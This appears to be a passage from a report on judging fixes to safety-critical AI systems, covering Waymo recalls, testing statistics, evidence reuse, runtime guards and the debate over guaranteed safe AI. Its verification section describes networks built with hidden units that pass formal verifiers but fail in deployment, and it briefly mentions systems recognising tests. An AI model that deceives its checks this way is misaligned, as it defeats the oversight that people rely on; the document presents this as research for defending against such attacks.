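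People will disagree about the weight of 50, so it helps to calculate the weight at which the decision changes. The patch breaks even when 64 + 6*w* = 120, so *w* is about 9. A developer who thinks that missing a stop sign is more than about nine times as bad as confusing two speed limits should reject the patch, whatever exact weight she would choose. She should settle the weights before seeing the results. If the test contains more rare cases than real use does, she also has to multiply each weight by how often such cases occur in use.

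Harm also depends on the people around the system. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) discusses replacing an alarm, where the risk depends on the balance between false and missed alarms, how the device presents alarms, and how its operators were trained. The risk is easy to assess only if the new alarm behaves almost exactly like the old one, which is a good reason to prefer a patch with few flips of any kind.

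A developer can also apply such weights earlier, during the repair. DISTRREP, one of the methods in the comparison by You and colleagues, searches for a separate patch for each kind of error, then combines the patches according to how risky each kind is.

### Testing the complete system

Improving one component can make the whole system worse. In August 2025 the robotaxi company Waymo released software with a new method for predicting what other road users would do. According to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), filed with NHTSA, the American road-safety regulator, the new predictions triggered an older feature meant to keep the cars from blocking buses, and some cars drove on past stopped school buses. Tests of the prediction method alone could easily have missed this problem.

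Safety devices need retesting as well. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) point out in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* that an update changes which failures a car's safety subsystem has to catch. Suppose the old model makes 100 dangerous errors in a test and the subsystem stops 99 of them. The patched model makes only 50, but they are of a different kind and the subsystem stops 45. The car now has five dangerous failures instead of one, even though the model makes fewer errors.

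### How a proof can fail in the product

A guaranteed repair needs the same four checks, and the developer also has to confirm that the proof holds for the deployed product. Littlewood and Strigini note that a proof applies to a formal description of a product and its environment, which may not match the real ones.

One difference is in the arithmetic. Computers store most numbers in a format called floating point, which keeps a limited number of digits. In the 32-bit version, 2²⁴ + 1 rounds to 2²⁴, so computing 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ from left to right gives 0. Subtracting 2²⁴ from itself first gives 1. Chips that do many additions in parallel may change the order depending on the software library or how many inputs they process at once.

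Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, used this effect to build networks that pass verification but fail in use. They took a digit reader trained to resist small changes to its images and added a few units that compute sums like the one above. Depending on the result, the extra units either do nothing or make the network give wrong answers. One of the networks was 98.11% accurate with 64-bit numbers and 0.11% accurate with 32-bit numbers. Another scored 98.11% when it processed ten images at a time and 0.11% when it processed them one by one, on the same graphics chip with the same library.

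The researchers then gave their networks to eight well-known verifiers, one of them in three configurations, and asked for proofs about the neighborhoods of 100 images. A verifier that accounted for the deployed behavior would have certified none of them. All the verifiers passed this test on the easiest of the three networks that react to the order of addition, but all failed on the hardest and on a network that reacts to precision. The hardest network did not misbehave in any of the eight environments the team tried, so the failures on it mostly point to a risk in other environments.

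These are deliberate attacks, and a company that repairs its own network faces less risk from them than one that buys a network from a supplier it doesn't trust. In a network no one has tampered with, rounding usually changes only the last few digits, but that is still enough to break a smallest-change repair whose specification has no margin. *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020) also warns that an attacker who controls only the inputs may find ones where rounding breaks a verified property.

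The best available remedy is to keep the hardware, library, precision and order of operations constant, and have the verifier follow exactly the same steps. Szász and colleagues proved that a common way of computing bounds is then valid for the deployed network, although they did not build such a verifier. Another option is fixed-point arithmetic, whose rounding error has a known limit. *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* similarly recommends quantized networks, which store each value as one of a small set of numbers.

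Quantization, a common way to compress a finished network so that it runs on cheaper hardware, can undo a repair. The small network from the earlier sections met its region specification after the engineer lowered one weight to 0.8. If quantization then rounds weights to the nearest quarter, 0.8 becomes 0.75, and the output at input 0.5 is −0.375, above the limit of −0.4. The developer should therefore verify the network after compressing it.

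The software that prepares the input can cause a similar failure. A proof for images with pixel values from 0 to 1 does not apply if the product sends values from 0 to 255, and a different resizing method can move a foggy image off the line that the proof covers. To catch such errors, the developer can send a few reference images through the full product and compare the values that reach the network with those used in the proof.

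### Errors in the verifier

Verifiers are complicated programs and have bugs too. In the 2023 verification competition, a team using the verifier Marabou reported proofs for every task in a set about vision transformers. The proofs were later found to be invalid because of a problem with an outside solver that Marabou relied on. No other team had found a counterexample, so nothing in the results contradicted the proofs.

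Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) built *SoundnessBench* to test for bugs that make verifiers certify networks wrongly. They randomly altered training inputs, then trained networks to get those altered inputs wrong while resisting every other small change. They discarded the cases in which a strong automated search could find an error, which left 206 hidden counterexamples in 26 networks. Any verifier that certifies a neighborhood containing one of these counterexamples must have a bug. The test exposed bugs in three established verifiers, including Marabou. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) included tasks from this benchmark.

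A developer can run a second, independently written verifier on the same network. A few verifiers output each proof in a form that a separate program can check. This is the better safeguard, but Zhou and colleagues note that it works only with particular verifiers. Searching for counterexamples on the deployed product itself also helps, because that search uses the real arithmetic and input software.

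Nobody knows how often a "proved" property turns out to be false. Littlewood and Strigini (2011) complained in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* that no one was collecting figures on this. Without such figures, a regulator has no basis for treating a verifier's answer as certain.

### What a test without failures proves

The evidence for a best-effort repair is how many times the patched system fails in a given number of trials. If the trials are independent and the system fails each one with probability *p*, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which is close to e^(−*np*) when *p* is small. That chance is about 5% when *np* = 3. So if a system passes *n* trials without failing, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

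A chatbot that gives no misleading answers to 300 test questions may therefore still mislead users once in 100 questions. To show that the rate is at most one in 10,000, testers need 30,000 questions without a failure. The 95% confidence level means that a system with a failure rate above the bound would have at most a 5% chance of passing. It does not mean that the system is 95% likely to be good enough, because that probability also depends on how good the system seemed before the test.

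The rule assumes that the trials resemble real use and are independent. Three hundred rewordings of ten questions are not independent, so they provide little more evidence than the ten questions alone. The rule also assumes that every failure is recognized. If the judge misses half of them, the true bound is twice the calculated one.

Testing can't feasibly show that a system meets a very strict reliability target. Civil aviation, for example, requires less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours for critical equipment. Littlewood and Strigini defend this figure as reasonable, because a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would still have about a 10% chance of one such failure. By the rule of three, showing with 95% confidence that a system meets this target requires three billion hours of testing without a failure. That would take about 342,000 years with one system running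 day and night, or about 34 years with 10,000 systems.

Butler and Finelli, two NASA researchers, reached the same conclusion in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They found one exception, for systems that make decisions rarely and that a computer can test quickly. If each test takes a tenth of a second, a program that receives ten inputs a second would need over a million years of testing to show that it meets their reliability target, while one that receives a single input a day would need 1.3 years. This is much more encouraging for a model that reads one scan per patient than for one that drives a car.

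Computers have become much faster since then, so developers can simulate enormous numbers of cases. Littlewood and Strigini (2011) argue that the main doubt is then about the test itself, particularly whether the simulation is realistic and whether the program that marks the answers is correct. Developers cannot find a failure that the simulator doesn't reproduce, even if they simulate a billion miles.

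### Has the fix reduced the failure rate?

A developer fixing a known failure usually wants to show that it has become much rarer, which takes less evidence than showing that it almost never happens. In the school-bus case, for example, the cars received 12 related citations in the 51 days from September 25 to November 14, 2025, or 0.235 a day, according to NHTSA's recall report.

Suppose Waymo wanted to show that its fix had cut this rate by 90%, to 0.0235 a day. By the rule of three, it would need 3/0.0235, or about 128 days without a citation. The company finished installing the fix on November 17 and filed its report 23 days later. If there were no citations in those 23 days, the upper bound on the new rate would be 3/23, or 0.13 a day, 55% of the old rate.

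Such a result would still be good evidence that the fix had some effect. At the old rate, 23 days would bring 5.4 citations on average, and the chance of none would be about 0.5%. But a fix that removed only half of the failures would have about a 7% chance of producing the same result.

The calculation depends on several assumptions:

- The cars meet as many stopped school buses per day as before. Schools closed for Thanksgiving during those 23 days, so they probably met fewer.
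- Citations are as likely as before to follow a violation, and they arrive promptly. A citation that takes three weeks to reach the company makes the fix look better than it is.
- The events are independent. Several violations at one badly placed bus stop would count as less evidence than the same number spread across a city.
- The old rate is exactly 0.235. It is in fact an estimate from 12 events, and some cars already had the fix during the last ten days of the period.

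The last assumption is easy to relax. If the new rate is a fraction *r* of the old one, each of the 12 events had a 51/(51 + *rt*) chance of falling in the 51 days before the fix rather than the *t* days after it. The chance that all 12 fell before the fix is that number to the 12th power, which equals 5% when *rt* = 14.5. Showing a 90% cut (*r* = 0.1) therefore takes about 145 days without an event. At the same 5% threshold, 23 days without an event show that the new rate is at most 63% of the old one.

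Before release, a developer can't count days without a violation, so she must generate encounters with stopped school buses herself. If the fleet passed 500 stopped buses a day, it would have 64,000 encounters in 128 days. A simulator can run that many quickly, but the result is only as reliable as its model of school buses. Replaying the 12 known violations is necessary and takes almost no time, but it measures efficacy and doesn't bound the failure rate.

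### Whether earlier evidence still counts

If a developer patches a system that has run for a million hours without a dangerous failure, then on the strictest view the count goes back to zero. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) says that tests support a claim about reliability only if they were run on the same version of the software. It says that evidence from earlier versions is probably unusable for machine-learning components, because nobody can explain their workings well enough to say what a change affects.

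Littlewood and Strigini observe that the harm from a bad fix is "unbounded", since a patch can introduce a failure far worse than the one it removes. They see no way to gain confidence in a fix except to run the new version for a long time without a failure. They show that someone who knows only that the system has run for *t* hours without failure should give it an even chance of running for another *t*. That person would therefore need to see a billion hours without failure before expecting an even chance of a billion more.

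Some engineers have hoped to get around this by using a statistical model to predict a program's reliability after its latest repair from the improvements after earlier ones. Butler and Finelli applied such a model to a program whose failure rate had dropped from 98% of inputs to less than 0.1% over six versions. Even if the trend continued perfectly, the program would need 23 repairs to reach the aviation target, and finding the last bug alone would take about 340,000 years. The trend may also break at any repair. Zhao and colleagues reject safety claims based on how quickly human drivers' interventions in self-driving cars are declining, although they consider such trends useful for planning.

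But discarding all earlier evidence after every small change is wasteful, and it could discourage developers from fixing minor faults. Some patches clearly leave earlier test results valid. If a filter deletes one exact phone number from a chatbot's replies, every earlier test in which the number did not appear remains valid. If a local patch comes with a proof that it leaves the output unchanged outside a stated region, earlier tests outside that region also remain valid. For other patches, the developer can run the new model on recorded inputs and keep the old evidence wherever the output is identical. This works less well for a self-driving car, because its actions affect its later inputs.

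When a patch changes behavior more widely, testers can use conservative Bayesian inference to count earlier evidence in part. Bayesian methods start from a belief about the failure rate and update it with test results. A complete belief gives a probability for every possible rate, which hardly anyone can justify. In the conservative version, testers make only a few statements about the rate, then use the least favorable belief that fits them.

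Zhao and colleagues consider a self-driving car that must be at least as safe as American human drivers, who had 1.09 fatalities per 100 million miles in 2013. By the rule of three, showing this with 95% confidence takes 275 million miles without a fatality. But an assessor might already be 90% confident that the car is a hundred times safer than human drivers, perhaps because it has a simple, well-tested emergency system. In the worst case, the remaining 10% of the assessor's belief is that the car's fatality rate is just above the human rate *p*, since that possibility takes the most fatality-free miles to rule out. After *n* such miles, the assessor's confidence that the car is safe enough is roughly 0.9/(0.9 + 0.1·e^(−*pn*)), which reaches 95% at 69 million miles. If the assessor were only 10% confident at the start, reaching 95% would take 476 million miles.

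If the company then updates the car after those 69 million miles, the distance the new version must drive depends on how sure the assessor is that it is no worse than the old one:

| Confidence that the new version is no worse | Further miles without a fatality |
|---|---|
| 100% | none |
| 99% | about 19 million |
| 80% | about 170 million |

A doubt of one percent thus adds 19 million miles to the testing required. At 80% confidence, the new version needs more miles than the old one did. This seemingly absurd result arises because the assessor had strong grounds for trusting the old design but has only a comparison to go on for the new one. If the same emergency system protects the new version, she may have equally strong grounds to trust it directly, and could then assess it from scratch with 69 million miles.

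Using what is known about the old system as the starting belief for the new one can be too optimistic, even if the new system is certainly better, as Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020) prove in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*. For example, suppose the old system had a 90% chance of being perfect and a 10% chance of failing once in 10 uses. A hundred clean tests would practically rule out the bad case. The new system also has a 90% chance of being perfect, but it is better because its bad case is only one failure in 1,000 uses. A hundred clean tests would hardly count against that bad case, so the new system's expected failure rate would be about 300 times higher than the old system's after the same tests.

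A modest amount of testing does help under their method. In one example, the assessor is 99% sure that the old system fails less than once in 1,000 uses and 90% sure that the new one is no worse. Before any tests, the worst-case expected failure rate of the new system is 11%. After 1,000 tests without a failure, it falls to 0.104%. More tests barely lower it further, because the assessor has claimed no failure rate better than one in 1,000 for the old system.

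Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, also object to counting old evidence either fully or not at all. In their example, a car moves from winter to summer driving, and 1,000 winter scenarios without a failure replace about 120 summer ones. They assume 90% confidence that summer is no worse, and support this with measurements showing that difficult scenarios make up 14% of winter driving and 9% of summer driving. They leave software updates to future work.

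Justifying such a percentage is the hard part for a patched neural network. A developer who has fine-tuned every weight and found 70 negative flips in 10,000 cases can hardly claim to be 99% sure that dangerous failures have not become more common. The claim is more plausible if the patch is narrow and none of the flips was dangerous, but none of the studies on conservative inference derives the percentage from flip counts.

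A company can also collect the missing evidence gradually. In *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini propose deploying a new system on a small scale and expanding its use only as its record of safe operation grows. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) explains that each stage relies on a conservative estimate of the chance that the system will run for a limited future period without failing. Expanding gradually keeps exposure small while there is little evidence, but the first users still bear an unmeasured risk.

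## Restricting or guarding the system

A developer who doesn't trust a patch can still make the product safer by withdrawing the update that caused the failure, restricting where and when the system runs, having a person confirm risky actions, or putting a runtime guard around the model.

Withdrawing the update worked for OpenAI with GPT-4o, but it isn't always an option. In May 2026, Waymo recalled its robotaxis because they might drive into floodwater. The recall covered driving systems produced since March 2022, so the company probably had no sound version to go back to.

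### The flooded-road recall

On April 20, 2026, an empty Waymo car in San Antonio came to a flooded road with a 40 mph speed limit. Its software detected that the water might be too deep, but the car slowed down and kept driving, and the flood swept it into a creek. As Waymo reported in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the company restricted its fleet the same day and decided four days later to recall all 3,791 affected systems. The restriction used weather-related controls and map changes to keep the cars away from fast roads when and where flooding was more likely.

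This interim remedy made the car less likely to encounter deep water, but didn't change what it would do if it did. NHTSA's reply letter, *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), has the heading "Remedy Not Supplied" and requires Waymo to file an amended report describing the final remedy.

An operating restriction can be part of a proof. Bak and Tran, for example, proved their collision-avoidance system safe for a range of speeds. Waymo's restriction was best-effort, because nobody can prove that forecasts and maps will identify every flood. It failed within a month. On May 20, more than two inches of rain fell on Atlanta during the afternoon rush hour, according to AJC's *Waymo resumes robotaxi service in Atlanta after flash flood pause* (2026). An empty Waymo got stuck on a flooded road before the National Weather Service had issued any flood alert, according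 to TTNews' *Waymo Halts Robotaxi Service in 5 Cities Over Flood Risk*. Waymo says these alerts are only one of its inputs. A weather limit cannot cover floods with other causes, such as a broken water main, and Waymo did not answer when a reporter asked how a car would respond to one, according to AJC's *Waymo Atlanta operations paused after robotaxis got stuck in flash floods* (2026).

Waymo then stopped all service in Atlanta, Austin, Dallas and Houston. San Antonio had been without service since late April, and Waymo soon stopped service in Nashville too, according to the Miami Herald's *Waymo suspends robotaxi service in 6 cities after floodwater incidents*. Waymo had been selling rides in 11 cities.

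Waymo doesn't seem to have released a final remedy by late November 2026, and it was still relying on restrictions. It reduced its San Francisco fleet ahead of a storm on November 18, but some cars still stalled on flooded streets, and it suspended service at around 11 a.m., according to The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026* (2026). Five days later it paused service before the next storm arrived, as St. Clair (2026) reports in *SF mayor says Waymo agrees to pause service Monday ahead of storm*. At least one car stopped in front of the water on November 18, but this doesn't show whether Waymo has corrected the fault, because the car was on a city street and the recall concerned faster roads.

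### The costs of a restriction

The most obvious drawback is lost service, often for longer than planned. On May 13, Texas Public Radio (2026) expected rides in San Antonio to resume that week, but they were still suspended on May 21. In the meantime, Waymo ran cars there without riders. This protects passengers while the company gathers experience, but it doesn't protect anyone else on the road.

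A restriction can also shift the hazard to other people. The car that stopped on November 18 blocked one of the few passable lanes on Oak Street, where water was spouting from manholes (Barmann, 2026, *Waymo Blocks Traffic on Flooded Oak Street*). People who can't get a robotaxi may drive through the flood themselves. That same morning, firefighters rescued two people from cars stranded in floodwater elsewhere in the city. Waymo's accident record would improve even if the people it stopped carrying had accidents in other cars instead.

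Restrictions also reduce the evidence about whether a fix works. If the cars never encounter a flood, a year without a flood accident shows only that the restriction works, and the software could be as bad as before. Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor who studies automated driving, told TTNews that Waymo needs data on these situations and will probably have to collect it with people driving or supervising. He considers a pause responsible in the short term, but argues that a robotaxi service eventually has to work in bad weather. Once the accidents stop, a company has little pressure to finish the repair, and if it doesn't collect such data, the restriction may become permanent without the company ever deciding that it should.

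The opposite mistake is to lift the limit too early. Waymo resumed service in Atlanta in late May, apparently without a final remedy. That may have been reasonable in dry weather, but the cars still depended on the weather monitoring that had missed the flood. *Waymo issues double safety recall days after California bans robotaxis from freeways* (Sinkewicz, 2026) reports that Waymo paused freeway driving in May over construction zones and resumed it in June, and that California banned robotaxis from freeways in November.

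Regulators could reduce both risks by asking for an exit condition on the day the limit starts. For floods, the condition might be 300 independent test encounters with deep water that all end in a safe stop. By the rule of three, that would show with 95% confidence that the car fails in at most 1% of such encounters. The company would also need a deadline for running the tests.

### Human confirmation

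A developer can let the model keep working but require a person to approve certain actions. This suits an AI agent that drafts payments or deletes files, because those actions can wait. It suits a self-driving car only when the car can stop safely and wait for an answer.

The number of people needed depends on how often the system asks for help. If each of 1,000 cars asks once an hour and each request takes three minutes, the requests keep 50 people busy. During the November storm, one San Francisco rider reported that his car had pulled over more than ten times in an hour and a half and that he could no longer reach support. If all 1,000 cars asked for help that often, the company would need about 330 people at once. A similar surge apparently happened during a power outage in December 2025, when dark traffic signals overwhelmed Waymo's remote staff and left cars standing in traffic, according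 to Particle.news' *Waymo Pauses San Francisco Robotaxis During Flash Flood Warning, Resumes Service*.

Human approval is therefore weakest in the conditions that cause many failures at once. It can also become a formality, because someone who has approved a hundred harmless requests is likely to look less carefully at the next one.

### How a runtime guard works

A runtime guard makes the decision automatically. The best-known design is the Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha and colleagues developed in the 1990s for process-control systems. It has three parts: an advanced controller that nobody has proved safe, a simple baseline controller, and a decision module that chooses between them. According to *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017), engineers certify the last two in advance. In a modern version, the advanced controller is a neural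 network, and the system repeats these steps many times a minute:

1. The network proposes an action.
2. The decision module, or monitor, calculates whether the baseline controller could still avoid the hazard after that action.
3. If it could, the action goes ahead.
4. If it could not, or if the monitor can't tell, the baseline controller takes over immediately.

The fallback can be much less capable than the network, as *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) stresses. It only has to keep the system safe. *Certified Control* (2021) describes a related arrangement in the Boeing 777. A complex controller flies the aircraft, and a second one, which uses control laws from the older 747, keeps the aircraft within the limits of that simpler design.

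The guard works only if it switches to the fallback while the fallback can still avoid the hazard. If a car's monitor waits until the car is about to hit something, even reliable brakes won't prevent the crash. Engineers use the term "recovery region" for the set of situations from which the fallback can still succeed, and the system must never leave this region.

A car traveling at 20 meters per second (about 45 mph) toward a stationary obstacle, with a fallback that brakes at 6 m/s², needs 20²/(2·6), or about 33 meters, to stop. But the monitor checks only every half second, and between checks the network could do anything, including accelerate. If the car can accelerate at 2 m/s², it might cover another 10.25 meters and reach 21 m/s before the next check. Stopping from that speed takes 36.75 meters. The monitor therefore has to switch to the fallback whenever the obstacle is less than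 47 meters away.

In general, for speed *v*, time *t* between checks, maximum acceleration *a* and braking rate *b*, the monitor switches when the distance is less than

*vt* + *at*²/2 + (*v* + *at*)²/(2*b*).

If the distance is at least this large, the car will be able to stop at the next check, whatever the network does before then. If it is smaller, the fallback brakes now, and the previous check ensured that the car has enough room to stop. This proves that a car that starts in the recovery region never hits the obstacle.

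### What the proof gains and what it needs

Because the formula doesn't refer to the network, its proof holds for a network of any size and still holds after the developer patches the network. This is a great advantage over a proof or test record that applies to only one version. Collins Aerospace's *Run Time Assurance Architecture for Learning Enabled Systems* (2020) allows for the possibility that the learned component may still behave unexpectedly and relies on the surrounding design to keep that behavior from affecting safety.

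Aviation has a standard for such designs, ASTM F3269, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021). It presents run-time assurance as an alternative to design-time assurance, which means showing before use that the complex function itself is safe. The guard's components must still meet the level of assurance that a safety assessment sets, according to AI Standards Hub's *ASTM F 3269*.

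The proof also depends on the numbers in the formula. On a wet road, the brakes might slow the car at only 3 m/s². A car that passed one check at 47 meters and started braking at the next would hit the obstacle at about 15 m/s (33 mph). Either the monitor has to use the wet-road figure all the time, which raises the switching distance to about 84 meters, or the developer has to restrict the car to dry roads. Guards and operating restrictions often depend on each other in this way.

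The monitor also needs reliable sensors. If it gets the distance to an obstacle from the same neural network that failed to detect the obstacle, it can calculate correctly and still not prevent a crash. A separate radar helps with solid obstacles, but measuring the depth of water ahead is harder. *Certified Control* proposes that the main controller give the monitor evidence that its action is safe, so that the monitor has to check this evidence but doesn't have to interpret the scene.

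The system also needs a safe state to fall back to. Stopping is safe for a car in many places, but an airplane can't stop in the air. Even pulling over can go wrong. During the May flood, a Waymo carrying Rachael Knudsen, a videographer for the Atlanta newspaper AJC, tried to pull over for safety and got stuck in a flooded church parking lot. A customer service agent had to reverse it out.

Finally, someone has to write the condition as a rule that can be checked. This is easy when the condition is about distance, and possible for some actions of a language model. For example, a few lines of code can stop an agent from making any payment above $100. There is no such rule for misleading replies, so a guard against them can only be a best-effort fix.

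### When the fallback is hard to verify

*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes two approaches for systems that need a complicated fallback. One is to do most of the verification before deployment, covering the fallback, the monitor and the switching logic. The other is to assume nothing about the fallback and check each of its plans during use.

*The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) takes the second approach. The fallback keeps producing complete escape plans, and the monitor stores the latest one it has confirmed to be safe. If the next proposal doesn't pass, the system follows the stored plan. The researchers proved that this works and used it to prevent collisions in groups of F-16s controlled by neural networks that occasionally gave unsafe commands. Like the braking formula, such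 a proof needs an accurate description of how the vehicles move.

### Needless interventions

A guard can be proven to prevent every collision and still often intervene unnecessarily. In the braking example, suppose the network would start braking 43 meters away, at 5 m/s². The car would stop with three meters to spare, but the guard takes over anyway. If the monitor checked ten times a second, the switching distance at 20 m/s would fall from 47 to about 36 meters, and the guard would not interrupt this maneuver.

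A deployer therefore needs to test the complete system and count both the hazards the guard prevented and the times it intervened needlessly. Suppose a guard steps in 400 times in a million miles, and replaying the recordings in a simulator shows that 20 of those cases would have ended in a crash without the guard. If one sudden stop in 100 causes a collision from behind, the guard prevents 20 crashes and causes about four. If a patch to the network then leaves only three real hazards but the guard still steps in about 400 times, the guard causes more crashes than it prevents, although the crashes from behind may be less severe. The developer has to count again after every patch, even though the proof is still valid.

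She also has to decide when the network gets control back. In the traditional design, the baseline controller keeps control permanently after a switch, as Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019) explain in *Neural Simplex Architecture*. That is tolerable for a single emergency, but after a needless intervention it leaves the user with the less capable controller. Their design returns control to the network and retrains it while the system runs, to make unsafe proposals less common. The system still needs the guard because retraining is only a best-effort fix.

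## Deciding whether an unguaranteed fix is good enough

A developer with a well-tested patch but no proof that it works can release it, wait for a better fix, or restrict the system while working on a fix. *Report on NSF Workshop on Science of Safe AI* (2025) summarizes the limits of tests and proofs, which hardly anyone disputes. People disagree about what a developer may release despite those limits.

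### The case for requiring guarantees

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) argues that AI in safety-critical roles should meet standards at least as strict as those for aircraft and nuclear plants, and that above some level of risk, developers should have to demonstrate that their systems meet these standards. In the paper's approach, a world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier shows that the system meets the specification in that model. The result can be a proof that covers every input or an upper limit on the probability of harm.

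A major objection to testing is that testers can miss what users or attackers later find. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT in detail for months, but users got around its safeguards within a day of its release. Test results also become unrepresentative if the system can recognize a test, or if people change their behavior in response to the system, for instance by driving more aggressively around self-driving cars.

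Dalrymple and colleagues point to bridges as a precedent. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and better theory later brought the rate below 0.4% per decade. But engineers achieved this with calculations and safety margins, so the example supports quantitative understanding more than it supports formal proof.

*Safety Is $\Pi_1$, Provability Is $\Sigma_1$* (2026) uses a stricter definition, calling a program safe only if no input can ever lead to a violation, and argues that only a proof can establish this. But some safe programs cannot be proved safe in a given formal theory, so a regulator who always required such a proof would have to reject them.

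Dalrymple launched a program based on these ideas, and the British research agency ARIA has put £59 million into it. The program originally aimed to run physical systems under mathematical guarantees and to build agreement that powerful AI should be deployed only behind a verified "gatekeeper". In the program's new thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), Ammann writes that such an agreement has become less likely and that AI has advanced faster than expected. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* explains that the agency canceled its planned second round of funding for physical applications and turned to cybersecurity and to tools that help AI agents produce verified software. The change leaves the claim about physical systems largely untested, but it doesn't show that the guarantees failed technically.

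### The objection that nobody can specify the world

Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used software-testing library, argues in *Formal Verification is Overrated* that someone still has to show that a world model matches reality, and he would rather that person worked out directly what could go wrong. His example is a proposal to make DNA-synthesis machines prove that each sequence is safe for humans. Biologists don't know what much of our own genetic material does, so nobody could write the model. He still wants verification to be one of several methods, and he likes the idea of using AI to write verified software.

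Young argues in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety* that the limits on specifying correct behavior are fundamental, partly because even simplified forms of a system checking its own meaning are NP-complete. That part of the argument is weaker than it sounds, because verifying a ReLU network is also NP-complete, and verifiers succeed on many such networks.

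Dalrymple and colleagues give three replies to the objection that the world is too complex to model. One is that a model can include its own uncertainty. If the model's chance of being wrong at each step is at most ε, a property proved for *n* steps holds in reality with a probability of at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. This is correct, but a useful guarantee over many steps requires a very small ε. With ε at one in 1,000, a proof about 1,000 steps guarantees only a 37% chance that the property holds, and a car that makes ten decisions a second takes 1,000 steps in 100 seconds.

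They also argue that if an AI could reliably carry out complicated plans, that would show that accurate world models are possible. That may be true of future systems, but it doesn't help anyone repair a chatbot now.

The best reply from advocates of guaranteed fixes is that every safety method relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. A proof covers every case in the model, but even a few test drives on real streets can include conditions nobody thought to model, such as glare or wet leaves. When a deployed system has just failed, some assumption about it was probably wrong, so a developer with a proof still needs to test the fix in the real world. Ammann accepts part of the critics' point, writing that as proofs become easier to produce, trust comes to depend on the specifications and assumptions, which people have to audit.

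The two sides agree most about proofs that cover parts of a system. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) notes that guarantees can cover only some modules. The braking guard is an example, since its proof doesn't depend on the network it protects.

### Tests within a safety case

Safety engineers usually put tests and proofs into a safety case, a structured argument that connects a claim, such as "this car is safe enough for these streets", to evidence and assumptions. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) lists formal methods as one of seven kinds of evidence.

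Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, argue that very high confidence requires thoroughly understanding how critical components work internally. Nobody understands a large neural network that well. In a later position paper, *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach* (2025), they urge developers to assure "safe use of AI" in the whole system instead of trying to assure "safe AI".

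Redundant parts can strengthen a system-level argument. If two detectors each miss one pedestrian in 1,000 and their failures are independent, both will miss only one in a million. But if fog blinds both, the second detector adds almost nothing. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) therefore warns against pooling evidence without checking for common causes of failure.

In *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment*, Koopman and Wagner (2020) accept releasing a car before the evidence is conclusive, because only large-scale use can supply the remaining evidence. In return, they expect as much testing as is feasible, rigorous engineering, monitoring that detects near misses, and a company culture that acts on them.

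They illustrate the remaining uncertainty with a developer who has collected 100 million miles of road data. An event that happens on average once every 100 million miles has a 37% chance of being absent from those data. If there are 50 kinds of event this rare, about 18 will be missing, and the cars will meet one of those 18 roughly every 5.4 million miles. If many of these encounters are fatal, the true rate of fatal crashes could be far higher than the tests suggest.

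This is the most practical position, but it depends heavily on the company. Koopman and Wagner say a company shouldn't excuse low initial standards by promising to fix bugs in later updates. A regulator can't easily tell such a promise from a real commitment until something goes wrong.

### The cost of waiting

Delay can also kill people. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) describes a model by Nidhi Kalra and David Groves in which cars 10% safer than human drivers go on sale in 2020, then improve, and save 1.1 million American lives by 2070. Nearly perfect cars introduced in 2040 save 580,000. Early introduction saved more lives over the long term in all 500 scenarios the researchers examined. RAND discloses that Kalra's spouse ran a self-driving vehicle company at the time and states that he had no influence on the work.

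The model assumes that the cars' safety at launch is known, which is its weak point for judging a patch. Koopman and Wagner rightly point out that this safety is usually what is in doubt. Kalra also warns that one bad crash could set off a backlash that stops the industry, and puts the right standard somewhere between slightly better than average and nearly perfect.

Slotkin, a neurosurgeon, makes the current version of the argument in *Why We Demand Perfect Machines Yet Tolerate Human Carnage*. He relies mainly on Waymo's comparison of its cars with human drivers, and he objects that people forgive human errors more readily than a machine's. His best example is the airbag. Early airbags killed some people, mostly children and small adults, and regulators let carmakers reduce the force of inflation instead of removing the airbags.

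In *AI vs. Human Drivers*, Schneier quotes Slotkin's comparison of robotaxis with medical trials, which researchers stop early if a treatment works so well that withholding it would be unethical. But unlike the treatment in a trial, a robotaxi's software keeps changing. The robotaxi data also come from the company, whereas an independent committee usually decides when to stop a trial. Standardized federal reporting by all robotaxi companies would help with the reliance on company data. Slotkin and the cardiologist Eric Topol organized an open letter calling for such reporting, according to Axios' *Doctors rally behind autonomous vehicles as public health issue* (2026).

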